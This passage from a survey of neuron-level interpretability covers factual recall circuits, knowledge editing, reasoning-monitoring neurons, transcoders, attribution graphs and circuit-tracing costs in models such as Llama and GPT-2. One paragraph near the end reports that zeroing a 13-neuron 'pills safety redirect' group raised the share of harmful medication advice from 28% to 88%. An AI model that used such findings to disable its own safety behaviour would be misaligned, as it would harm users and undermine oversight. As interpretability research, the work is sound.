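The log-probability score finds what Yu and Ananiadou call value neurons, which directly raise the answer's probability. Many have output vectors that are easy to interpret. One in layer 29 of GPT-2 large, for example, promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other countries. The highest-scoring layers were all deep in the network, partly because the method relies on vocabulary projections, which work poorly in early layers and miss indirect effects.

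Something must also make the value neurons active. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that do this query neurons, and they find them by working backwards from the value neurons' input weights. The stream entering a value neuron is a sum of earlier contributions, so its product with the input weights is a sum as well:

input to the value neuron = Σ over earlier units *q* of (input weights · output of *q*)

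Each term shows how much one earlier unit raises or lowers the value neuron's input. A query neuron's score for a whole prediction is the sum of its terms for many value neurons, with more weight given to the important ones. Computing the terms and scores doesn't require another run of the model.

Yu and Ananiadou found that attention neurons in middle-to-deep layers activate the MLP value neurons, while MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activate the attention neurons. Setting 1,000 of these shallower query neurons to zero for each sentence cut the answer's probability by about 95% in both models. Removing 1,000 random neurons cut it by about 1%. They did not report how removing the query neurons affected unrelated answers, so some of these neurons may be needed for almost any prediction. Few of the query neurons had output vectors recognisably related to the answer.

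The inner product measures how much a query neuron contributes to the value neuron's input, not to its activation. Yu and Ananiadou leave out the nonlinear function between the two because it usually preserves the order of the contributions. But if the function turns every negative input into zero, a query neuron can have a positive inner product without affecting the activation. For example, if the other contributions sum to −5 and a query neuron adds 2, the activation is zero with or without that query neuron. In Llama, the activation is also a product of two numbers, and a query neuron can raise one while lowering the other.

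For attention neurons, a query neuron's effect depends on what the head copies and how much the head attends to each position. The inner product measures only what the head copies, so its main omission is the contribution of a query neuron that helps by making the head attend to the subject. It also omits longer routes, in which a query neuron first activates something else.

### Where two-hop queries go wrong

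*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) combines the two scores in a method called logit flow. The method adds up the scores of value neurons at each layer and token position and plots the totals as a map. A second map does the same for the MLP neurons that activate the 300 most important attention neurons.

They first applied logit flow to single-hop queries such as "Mozart's mother is", which Llama 2 7B should complete with "Maria". They used 889 cases in which the model answered the first hop, the second hop and the combined question correctly. The maps suggested four stages:

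1. Entity subject enrichment: MLP neurons at "Mozart" add information about him to the stream.
2. Entity attribute extraction: attention neurons extract this information from his position.
3. Relation subject enrichment: deeper MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last token process what attention has extracted.
4. Relation attribute extraction: deep attention and MLP neurons at these later positions select "Maria".

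The last two stages have to happen at positions after the name, because the state at "Mozart" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father". Yu and colleagues checked this by measuring the difference between the logits of "Maria" and "Leopold", the name of Mozart's father. The difference was small in every layer at "Mozart" but rose sharply at the later positions after layers 19 to 20.

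For the two-hop query "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the right answer is "Leopold" and the bridge entity is "Maria". Yu and colleagues examined 568 such queries in which all three entities were people. They compared how the model ranked the right answer, the bridge entity, and the person reached by skipping the first relation, in this case Mozart's wife Constanze. The right answer ranked highest of the three in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the third person in 5.3%, so the model's usual mistake was to stop after the first hop.

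In their explanation, the state at "mother" is the same as in the single-hop query, so the upper layers there already promote "Maria". If attention copies this state to the last token at about layer 28, only the few remaining layers can use it to find Maria's spouse. Those layers make "Leopold" more likely, but the copied state makes "Maria" more likely still. This partly agrees with the hypothesis that the model resolves the first hop too late, except that some of the second hop still takes place and the bridge entity outranks its answer.

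The maps fit this account. In Llama 3.1 8B, logit flow assigned 6.38% of the total importance to the first relation's position when the model answered correctly and 32.18% when it gave the bridge entity instead. Activation patching showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 4.98% and 18.00%. In Llama 2 7B, the patching figures were 1.66% and 5.43%.

However, logit flow scores neurons by their effect on whatever the model predicts. It traces "Leopold" in the successes and "Maria" in the failures, and the position of "mother" should matter more for "Maria". Some of the gap would therefore appear even if late copying did not cause the failures. Tracing both names in both groups would separate these explanations.

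Yu and colleagues also tried to repair the failures with an added component called back attention. After a normal forward pass, it lets an early layer attend to states from higher layers, and the model then runs again. They trained only this component. Adding it to layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy on two-hop queries from 8.8% to 42.7%. In a separate arithmetic test with Llama-7B, adding it at layer 6 helped most, and the benefit declined steadily in higher layers. We would expect this decline if the repair works by giving the model more layers in which to use the intermediate result. Some of the improvement on two-hop queries may also come from the training, which adapted the component to each task.

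### Editing facts in a chain

If different neurons handle different hops, an edit to one fact may have to change more than the layer that outputs it. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. In one example, an edit changes an athlete's sport from basketball to football, so the model should also change its answer about the country where his sport originated.

They used the log-probability score to find value neurons and inner products to find query neurons. They propose that the intermediate entity, here the sport, acts through query neurons that activate the value neurons for the next hop. To test this, they removed the top 100 query neurons from one layer of GPT-J at a time. Performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% for layer 16 and 61.9% for layer 18. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17, while value neurons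 elsewhere changed little. This is better evidence than an inner product because it shows that removing query neurons makes value neurons less active.

Yang and colleagues then edited the layers with the highest total scores, first the value layers and then the query layers. ACE answered 46.45% of multi-hop questions correctly on average in GPT-J and 58.24% in Qwen3-8B. The best older results were 38.58% with MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many facts, and 28.79% with ROME itself. In GPT-J, ACE's advantage came from questions with several edited facts. On questions that required only one edited fact, MEMIT scored 64.30% and ACE 45.26%.

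Editing more layers doesn't explain ACE's improvement. When the older methods edited as many layers as ACE, their averages rose by at most 3.3 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, leaving out ACE's three most important query layers lowered its average from 58.24% to 45.26%, and leaving out the top two value layers lowered it to 34.68%.

It is less clear that the neuron scores led to the right layers. Yang and colleagues place GPT-J's query layers at 16 to 18 in their analysis but list them as 3 to 8 in their experimental settings. ACE also updates whole MLP matrices, so its success can't confirm the role of individual neurons. The test prompts included worked examples with written intermediate steps, so a better score doesn't necessarily show better reasoning without written steps.

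One small experiment tested individual neurons, using the single-hop prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". When Yang and colleagues removed 27 high-scoring neurons whose projections included the right answer, Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 3.2% of 1,000 samples. When they instead removed 27 other high-scoring neurons, whose projections did not include it, accuracy was 59.4%. For this prompt at least, the first group mattered more than its scores alone would suggest.

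### Neurons that signal when to stop or correct a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. These chains have no single intermediate answer for which to score neurons. In *NEAT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead scored neurons for the marker that ends the reasoning. Models often keep checking a solution long after they have found it, so the researchers looked for neurons that could show when to stop.

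They had each model solve 20 mathematics problems and applied the log-probability score at the point where it wrote the end marker. They took the top 300 MLP neurons for each problem and kept those that appeared on most of the lists and were active mainly towards the end of the reasoning. To measure the timing, they averaged the positions at which a neuron was active, weighted by its activation, and divided by the length of the text. They set the threshold at 0.6. In a ten-step text, a neuron active equally throughout would get 0.55, and one active equally at steps 8 and 10 would get 0.9.

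While the model solves a new problem, NEAT compares the activations of these exit neurons with their average pattern at the end marker. If the match is strong, NEAT ends the reasoning. If the match is moderate, NEAT only prevents the model from writing words such as "Wait" and "However", which tend to begin another round of checking.

Across six models and four benchmarks, NEAT shortened the output by an average of 22% to 28%, depending on the model, and accuracy barely changed. In Qwen3-14B, for example, average accuracy went from 80.1% to 80.5%. The Qwen3 models also took 21% to 23% less time per question on a set of competition problems, since reading activations that the model computes anyway adds very little computation.

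These neurons may only be good indicators that the reasoning is ending. NEAT changes what the model writes without altering the neurons, so the results don't show that the neurons cause the reasoning to end. Liu and colleagues compared them with other neurons on 500 mathematics problems, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to imitate the longer reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Signal for stopping | Accuracy | Average tokens |
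|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 3,743 |
| NEAT's exit neurons | 92.2% | 2,914 |
| Most active neurons | 88.8% | 2,458 |
| Random neurons | 77.8% | 1,562 |

The control neurons gave lower accuracy, but they also stopped the model much earlier. When Liu and colleagues used their own exit neurons with a lower threshold and without blocking any words, accuracy fell to 87.2% at 2,287 tokens, close to the result for the most active neurons. Only a comparison at equal length would show how much the selection method contributes.

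In *NeuReasoner*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) monitored neurons for three kinds of failure: making errors within a step, going back and forth between similar attempts, and overthinking easy questions. They examined one layer in the middle of each model and counted attention heads as neurons along with the MLP neurons. They used DePass, an attribution method, to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the logit of every token the model wrote. They kept the neurons that ranked among the top contributors at every point in a failed passage.

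They then trained small classifiers to recognise each failure from how the activations rose and fell over time. Errors within a step came with sharp spikes, for example, and repeated attempts with periodic waves. When a classifier detects either of these failures, NeuReasoner inserts a special token that the model was fine-tuned to respond to by diagnosing and correcting its work. For an easy question, it inserts a sentence that ends the reasoning.

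Dong, Jiang and colleagues report performance gains of up to 27.0% and token reductions of 19.6% to 63.3%. These results cover the whole system, including the fine-tuning, so they don't isolate the neurons' contribution. The selected neurons contribute strongly throughout a failed passage, but they may contribute just as strongly throughout a successful one. The later comparison of failed and successful passages helps the classifiers distinguish the two, but it doesn't show that these neurons cause the failures.

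### Neurons associated with productive or correct reasoning

The log-probability score is useful only when there is a token to explain. Two other studies compared activations over whole chains of thought. In *NEX*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to judge the quality of a chain without knowing the right answer. They divided each text into rows of 32 tokens and counted how many MLP neurons became active for the first time in each row. A statistical model then used these counts to separate exploration phases, when many new neurons become active, from phases when the language model mostly reuses earlier ones.

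NEX gives a neuron credit if it first becomes active during exploration and the neurons introduced with it are used more than usual in the next phase. The number of newly active neurons must also fall between the two phases. Otherwise the neuron gets a mark against it. After 100 problems, its weight is

weight = tanh(log(credit / marks against))

which ranges from −1 to 1. A neuron with three times as much credit as marks against it has a weight of 0.8. The score of a response is the share of its weighted activation that comes from neurons with positive weights.

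Two annotators, judging by wording, agreed with 89.6% of the phase labels in a sample of 2,858 passages. Agreement was 98.2% for exploration and 81.0% for the other phase. This supports the division into phases, but not the assumption that reused neurons indicate good reasoning. A comparison with accuracy across 19 variants of Qwen3-4B is more relevant to that assumption. Accuracy rose with the number of exploration phases up to about 12 per response and then fell, whereas the NEX score rose roughly in line with accuracy. NEX can therefore help choose between responses or model variants, but it doesn't make any one model more accurate or its output shorter.

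Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran a causal test by copying neurons from one model into another. Accuracy improved when the copied neurons had positive weights and fell when they had negative ones. This makes it less likely that the weights merely reflect some other property of good responses, such as length.

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, used correct answers to choose neurons. They sampled several chains of thought for the same question and paired those that led to right and wrong answers. For each MLP neuron they calculated

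difference = average activation in correct chains − average activation in incorrect chains

They kept a neuron only if its average had opposite signs in correct and incorrect chains, then ranked the remaining neurons by the size of the difference. A neuron that averages 0.3 in correct chains and −0.2 in incorrect ones would qualify, with a difference of 0.5, but one that averages 2.0 and 1.2 would be excluded because both averages are positive, even though they differ by 0.8.

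Such a difference is only a correlation, since a neuron might respond to a mistake the model has already made. To test whether the neurons affect the outcome, Dong, Yan and colleagues added a multiple of each neuron's difference to its activation at every step of a new solution. They intervened only when a separate classifier predicted from the prompt that the model would fail. They call the whole method AdaRAS.

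In Qwen3-1.7B, this raised accuracy from 47.83% to 60.87% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 40.91% to 54.55% on problems from the 2025 AIME. Both gains amount to three more correct answers, out of 23 problems for 2024 and 22 for 2025, so their size is very uncertain. The gain was 5.34 percentage points on a larger set of AIME problems and 0.76 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the larger Qwen3-4B, AdaRAS improved accuracy on all ten benchmarks.

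Steering random neurons lowered accuracy, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters. On programming tasks, neurons selected on AIME problems worked about as well as neurons selected on the programming tasks themselves, so they may affect something more general than mathematical skill. Pushing these neurons in a certain direction can help the model reach the right answer, but their usual values may not be what causes wrong answers, because the added activation could be compensating for a fault elsewhere.

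## Tracing circuits made of neurons

Every method that scores single neurons assumes that a neuron is a useful unit of explanation. The usual objection is polysemanticity, which means that one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. If a neuron responds to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, knowing that it matters for an answer reveals little about how the model produced that answer.

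The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. Concept A could set them to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron then responds to all three concepts. Later layers can still recognise A by taking the inner product of the neurons' activations with A's direction, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

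A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts for reasons other than superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three. In one, the model has room for a separate direction for every concept, but those directions don't line up with individual neurons.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied how many neurons models spread a concept across. They trained probes to detect a property of the input from only *k* neurons, and varied *k*. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with a hundred, that neuron carries the information by itself. Like any probes, these can't show whether the model uses the information.

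### Learned features, their training cost and their errors

Many researchers responded to polysemanticity by replacing neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, then rebuilds *x* from that list:

*f* = *g*(*W*in(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

rebuilt *x* = *W*out *f* + *b*

Training minimises the difference between *x* and its rebuilt version while keeping most entries of *f* at zero. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would learn three features, one for each concept.

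A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP, predicting its output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If *a*(*j*) stands for the feature activations at layer *j*, then

predicted MLP output at layer *i* = Σ over *j* ≤ *i* of *W*(*j*→*i*) · *a*(*j*)

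One feature can therefore stand for something that the original model repeats in several MLPs, which makes the resulting circuit simpler.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a cross-layer transcoder can require significant cost and effort, though researchers can then use it on any number of prompts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer would need two vectors per feature, or roughly 8.6 billion weights in total, slightly more than the model itself. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features would need one input vector and an average of 16.5 output vectors per feature, or roughly 75 billion weights.

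Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. At the earlier speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assuming a billion tokens of text, the autoencoders would take about 8 days to train and the transcoder about 54 days, including the model's own forward passes. Software that skips inactive features could shorten both times.

Replacing MLPs with learned features also introduces errors, and errors in early layers can compound in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for that model, which had 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens, which the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, but the mismatch is still large.

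To study a particular prompt, researchers add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the two models may still produce that output by different mechanisms.

### Anthropic's attribution graph for the Dallas question

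*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. The study's transcoder had 30 million features.

The method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times the strength of its linear connection to the target, with the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their values from the model's run on the prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

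The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one route in the graph led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features that promote "Austin". Another led from "capital" features through a group of features that promote capitals in general. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs both reasoning steps but also uses a shortcut from memory.

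They then tested the groups in the original model by setting their features to a negative multiple of the usual values. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but left the general capital features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the general capital group made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In another test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features that they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step because the test changed the bridge entity without changing the question.

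Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attended to "Dallas".

Ameisen and colleagues note that the same procedure could use MLP neurons instead of learned features. Arora and colleagues tested this. They criticise the earlier work for comparing transcoders only with neurons above an activation threshold, a comparison that doesn't show what gradient-based tracing could do with neurons. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

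### Why the choice of neuron matters

Some earlier comparisons with autoencoders treated each coordinate of the MLP's output as a neuron, although single coordinates there, as in the residual stream, are no more special than any other direction. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations inside the MLP, before the second matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these per layer, or 458,752 in all.

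Scores for hidden activations had more extreme values than scores for MLP outputs, so a few neurons could account for much of the effect. High-scoring hidden activations also occurred throughout the model, whereas the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers. On the grammar tests described below, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

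### RelP: one backward pass through a simplified model

Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. RelP runs the model normally but simplifies the backward pass by holding some quantities fixed at their values from that run.

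| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The stream divided by a measure of its size | The measure of size |
| Gate of an MLP neuron | *g* × *s*(*g*), where *s*(*g*) is between 0 and 1 | *s*(*g*) |
| Attention | A weighted sum over positions | The attention weights |

The neuron's activation is still a product, *s* × *g* × *u*, where *g* and *u* come from its two sets of input weights. Suppose *s* = 0.88, *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, so the activation is 5.28. Multiplying either *g* or *u* by its gradient gives 5.28, so together they get credit for 10.56, twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient through the product, so *g* and *u* get 2.64 each.

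RelP then scores a neuron much as attribution patching does. It takes the difference between the neuron's activations on the prompt and on a counterfactual input, and multiplies it by the gradient from the simplified model. If there is no counterfactual input, RelP uses zero as the second activation. The scores of all the coordinates of the residual stream at any layer then add up to the logit. This makes the scores consistent with one another, but they still need testing against real interventions.

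Because this version of RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it attributes no effect to a neuron that matters only by changing where a head attends, as the S-inhibition heads did in the indirect-object circuit. AtP\* instead calculates the change in the attention weights exactly.

RelP's advantage also seems to depend on which units make up the circuit. Arora and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of circuits made from attention heads and whole MLPs in Llama 3.1. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. Over five tasks, the average gap was 0.08 for both RelP and edge attribution patching, the simpler gradient method. The evidence for RelP's advantage therefore comes mainly from the results for neurons.

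### Subject–verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues ran their main tests on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

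They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten and gave worse results in almost every setting. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features, even though the autoencoder circuits could include error terms.

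Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them without counterfactual inputs, and when they ablated the remaining neurons by setting them to zero instead of to their averages. Results were similar for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The individual neurons were somewhat interpretable. In a 500-node circuit for one of the sentence patterns, neurons in middle layers responded to whether the subject was singular or plural, and neurons in late layers affected the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 30 was strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. These words share roughly the grammatical property that the task requires, although the neuron looks polysemantic.

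These sentences are an easy case for a small circuit. The answer depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the test sentences follow the same patterns as those used to find the neurons. Setting the other neurons to their averages also preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to carry the subject's number. A question with thousands of possible answers might need many more neurons.

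### The edges are much less sparse

Arora and colleagues next looked for connections, or edges, among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. An edge's weight is the share of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source neuron, multiplied by the target's score. If the source contributes 0.6 to a target activation of 2.0, its share is 0.3. With a target score of 1.5, the edge weight is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45.

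One backward pass from a target can give the weights for all its sources, but each target needs its own pass. After the single pass that scores the neurons, the whole graph therefore needs up to about 1,000 more per example.

The best version of the method counted only direct connections, not routes through other MLPs. Arora and colleagues report that it reached over 80% faithfulness with about 10⁵ edges, which they describe as 10% of the candidates. These figures don't agree, because a thousand neurons form at most 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so 10⁵ edges would be at least 20% of the candidates.

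The circuit is far from simple on either reading. If it keeps all 1,000 neurons, it has 50 to 100 edges per neuron. The paper's title calls neuron circuits sparse, which fairly describes the neurons but not their connections.

### From Dallas to Austin in Llama

To study multi-step reasoning, Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions. They used RelP without counterfactual inputs and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers.

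For the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", this left 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions of these neurons to choose 23 with clear meanings, then sorted those into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
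| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the model and the units are different. But the neurons are less specific than the group names suggest. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model answer with the capital of another state, as we would expect if the answer depends on the bridge entity.

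The "state" group may have failed because Dallas and "capital" are enough to identify Austin, but the experiment can't rule out that its neurons are unimportant. The positive results are also slightly inflated because the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group. Steering random groups of the same size at the same strength would show how easily the answer changes.

Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions by varying the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value. The neuron's description is the word "is" in connection with state capitals.

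They take this as evidence that the model works out the capital internally from the state. The switch shows that the state is available as an answer, but this neuron may only signal that the answer should be a capital, while other neurons determine which one. Without intervention, the models Yu and colleagues studied often made the same error, giving the bridge entity instead of the final answer.

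Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand before drawing the circuits. These neurons, in layers 2 to 23, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Leaving them out makes the circuit more specific to the question, but the model may still need them to produce the answer. The steering tests also don't show whether the remaining 245 to 257 neurons, let alone the chosen 23, could produce the answer with everything else ablated.

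### Neurons that track the last digit of a sum

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer is larger or smaller when the sum ends in a particular digit.

The measure is the probability that a neuron's score is higher on a random problem with a given digit than on a random problem without it. A value of 0.5 means the score contains no information about the digit. For every digit, at least one neuron had a value of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. One neuron reached 0.99 for sums ending in 7.

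With so many neurons to choose from, some could appear to follow a pattern by chance. To check for this, the researchers repeated the search using remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no common factor with 10, the values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to be a chance result.

The automatic descriptions were less successful. They describe the neuron for sums ending in 7 as responding to years such as 2017 and 1797. This hints at the neuron's role but doesn't mention addition, so a researcher who relied on descriptions alone could easily have missed that role.

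### ADAG: automatic grouping and description

Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by hand takes expert judgement, and doing so for thousands of prompts is impractical. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this step. Their system takes the neurons that RelP has selected and works as follows:

1. For each neuron and prompt, use gradients to calculate how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer.
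2. Compare every pair of neurons on both measures and combine the two similarities.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups.
4. Have a language model write several descriptions of each group, and keep the ones that best allow another model to predict the group's contributions.

Step 1 replaces the usual practice of describing a neuron from the text just around the token where it is active. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

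Step 2 uses the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities, which is low if either is low. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Negative similarities count as zero, so neurons with opposite effects on the answer rarely end up in the same group. With 64 groups, 0.0% of pairs within a group had opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

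The descriptions were tested on groups that people had already identified in the Dallas circuit, and scored by the correlation between predicted and actual contributions. For input tokens, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.774 and those of a human expert 0.779. For effects on the answer, the automatic descriptions scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. However, the system had an advantage because it chose the best of 20 descriptions using the same score.

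Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system on the capitals questions and set each group's activations to zero. The table shows some of the results for three questions, with ADAG's labels for the groups.

| Right answer | Group set to zero | Most likely answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Austin | Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
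| Sacramento | Capital city first token | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% |
| Sacramento | Los Angeles California | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
| Atlanta | State name bias | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |
| Atlanta | Georgia Savannah | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |

The group of neurons that promotes capitals had a consistent role in the first two questions, but the evidence for the bridge entity was less consistent. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, while ablating the equivalent California group left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only slightly below its level after most other ablations. The model may have a backup or a shortcut for the better-known city, or the California group may not include all the relevant neurons.

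On the third question, "Georgia" was the top answer after 19 of the 20 ablations, so the unmodified model probably gets this question wrong by stopping at the state. "Atlanta" came first only when the "state name bias" group was ablated. This result is useful because it identifies neurons that may contribute to an error, whereas most circuit studies examine only correct answers.

ADAG also traces circuits more efficiently than the original implementation. Processing all 10,000 addition problems took about six hours on four H100 GPUs, or roughly 9 seconds of GPU time per problem, excluding time spent on the descriptions.

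Arora and colleagues also studied a less artificial task, analysing 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous advice about taking pills. On the original prompt, 28% of replies were harmful. ADAG had labelled one group of 13 neurons "pills safety redirect", and setting these neurons to zero raised the harmful share to 88%, although 21% of the replies were then incoherent. Small groups of neurons can therefore affect whole replies as well as single words. The researchers traced each circuit back from the last token before the reply, so a circuit can include neurons at any token of the prompt but leaves out the steps the model takes while writing the reply.

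## Costs and errors of the methods compared

Researchers can choose which units to score separately from how to estimate their importance. A common explanation for the interest in single neurons, that causal tracing and circuit discovery take too much computation, combines these two choices.

The table compares three kinds of unit and three ways of scoring them. The pass counts are for one prompt in Llama-7B. For exhaustive patching, they cover one token position and exclude the runs that produce the saved activations.

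| Unit | Estimator | Passes | Memory beyond the model | Prior training | Counterfactual input | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Exhaustive patching | 1,056 | Saved activations | None | Usually | Misses units with backups |
| Component | Gradient | 3 | Activations and gradients | None | Usually | Inaccurate for large changes |
| Component | Static score | 1 | Saved activations | None | No | Misses indirect effects |
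| Neuron | Exhaustive patching | 352,256 | Saved activations | None | Usually | Misses units with backups |
| Neuron | Gradient | 3 | Activations and gradients | None | Usually, but optional for RelP | Misses effects that cancel |
| Neuron | Static score | 1 | Up to 23 GB of stored projections | None | No | Misses indirect effects |
| Learned feature | Exhaustive patching | 7,000 to 18,000 | 17 GB of autoencoder weights | Autoencoders | Usually | Reconstruction error, missed backups |
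| Learned feature | Gradient | 3 | 17 GB, plus activations and gradients | Autoencoders | Usually | Reconstruction error, cancelling effects |
| Learned feature | Static score | 1 | 17 GB | Autoencoders | No | Reconstruction error, missed indirect effects |

The 17 GB figure is the size of the autoencoders in the earlier Llama 3.1 8B example, at two bytes per weight. The pass count for learned features is a rough estimate. A model has far more features than neurons, but most are inactive on any given token and need no patching. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons, and say this leaves 20 to 50 times fewer units to test. The estimate applies that ratio to Llama-7B.

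Exhaustive patching needs 334 times as many passes for neurons as for components, which is a reason to stay with components. Gradients and static scores need the same number of passes for both, so compute is no reason to prefer either unit. The compute that patching requires therefore explains why researchers use estimates that need less, but they must choose neurons for another reason, such as finer detail.

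Analysing neurons takes fewer resources than analysing learned features, which need extra training. Arora and colleagues note that tracing neuron circuits also doesn't require loading autoencoders into memory. Scoring units can also take fewer resources than scoring edges, because there are far more edges.

### ACDC, EAP-IG and a learned policy

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) measured circuit size and faithfulness for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, comparing ACDC, EAP-IG and a new method that learns how to search for circuits. The pass counts above don't show how large a circuit each method needs to reach a given faithfulness.

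The new method trains a policy, a small neural network that chooses which edges to remove. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops. One forward pass then measures the effect of the whole cut. Khadka trained the policy on four variants of each of three tasks and held out seven other behaviours.

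Faithfulness here is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model:

faithfulness = 1 − (divergence of the circuit) / (divergence with every edge cut)

The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. Where a method fell short, the score it reached is in brackets. Khadka ran EAP-IG with two metrics, and the table uses the better result.

| Behaviour | ACDC passes | ACDC edges | EAP-IG edges | Policy edges |
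|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 11,918 | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 4,383 | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python documentation | 19,940 | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 4,155 | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6,590 | 163 | 700 | 440 |
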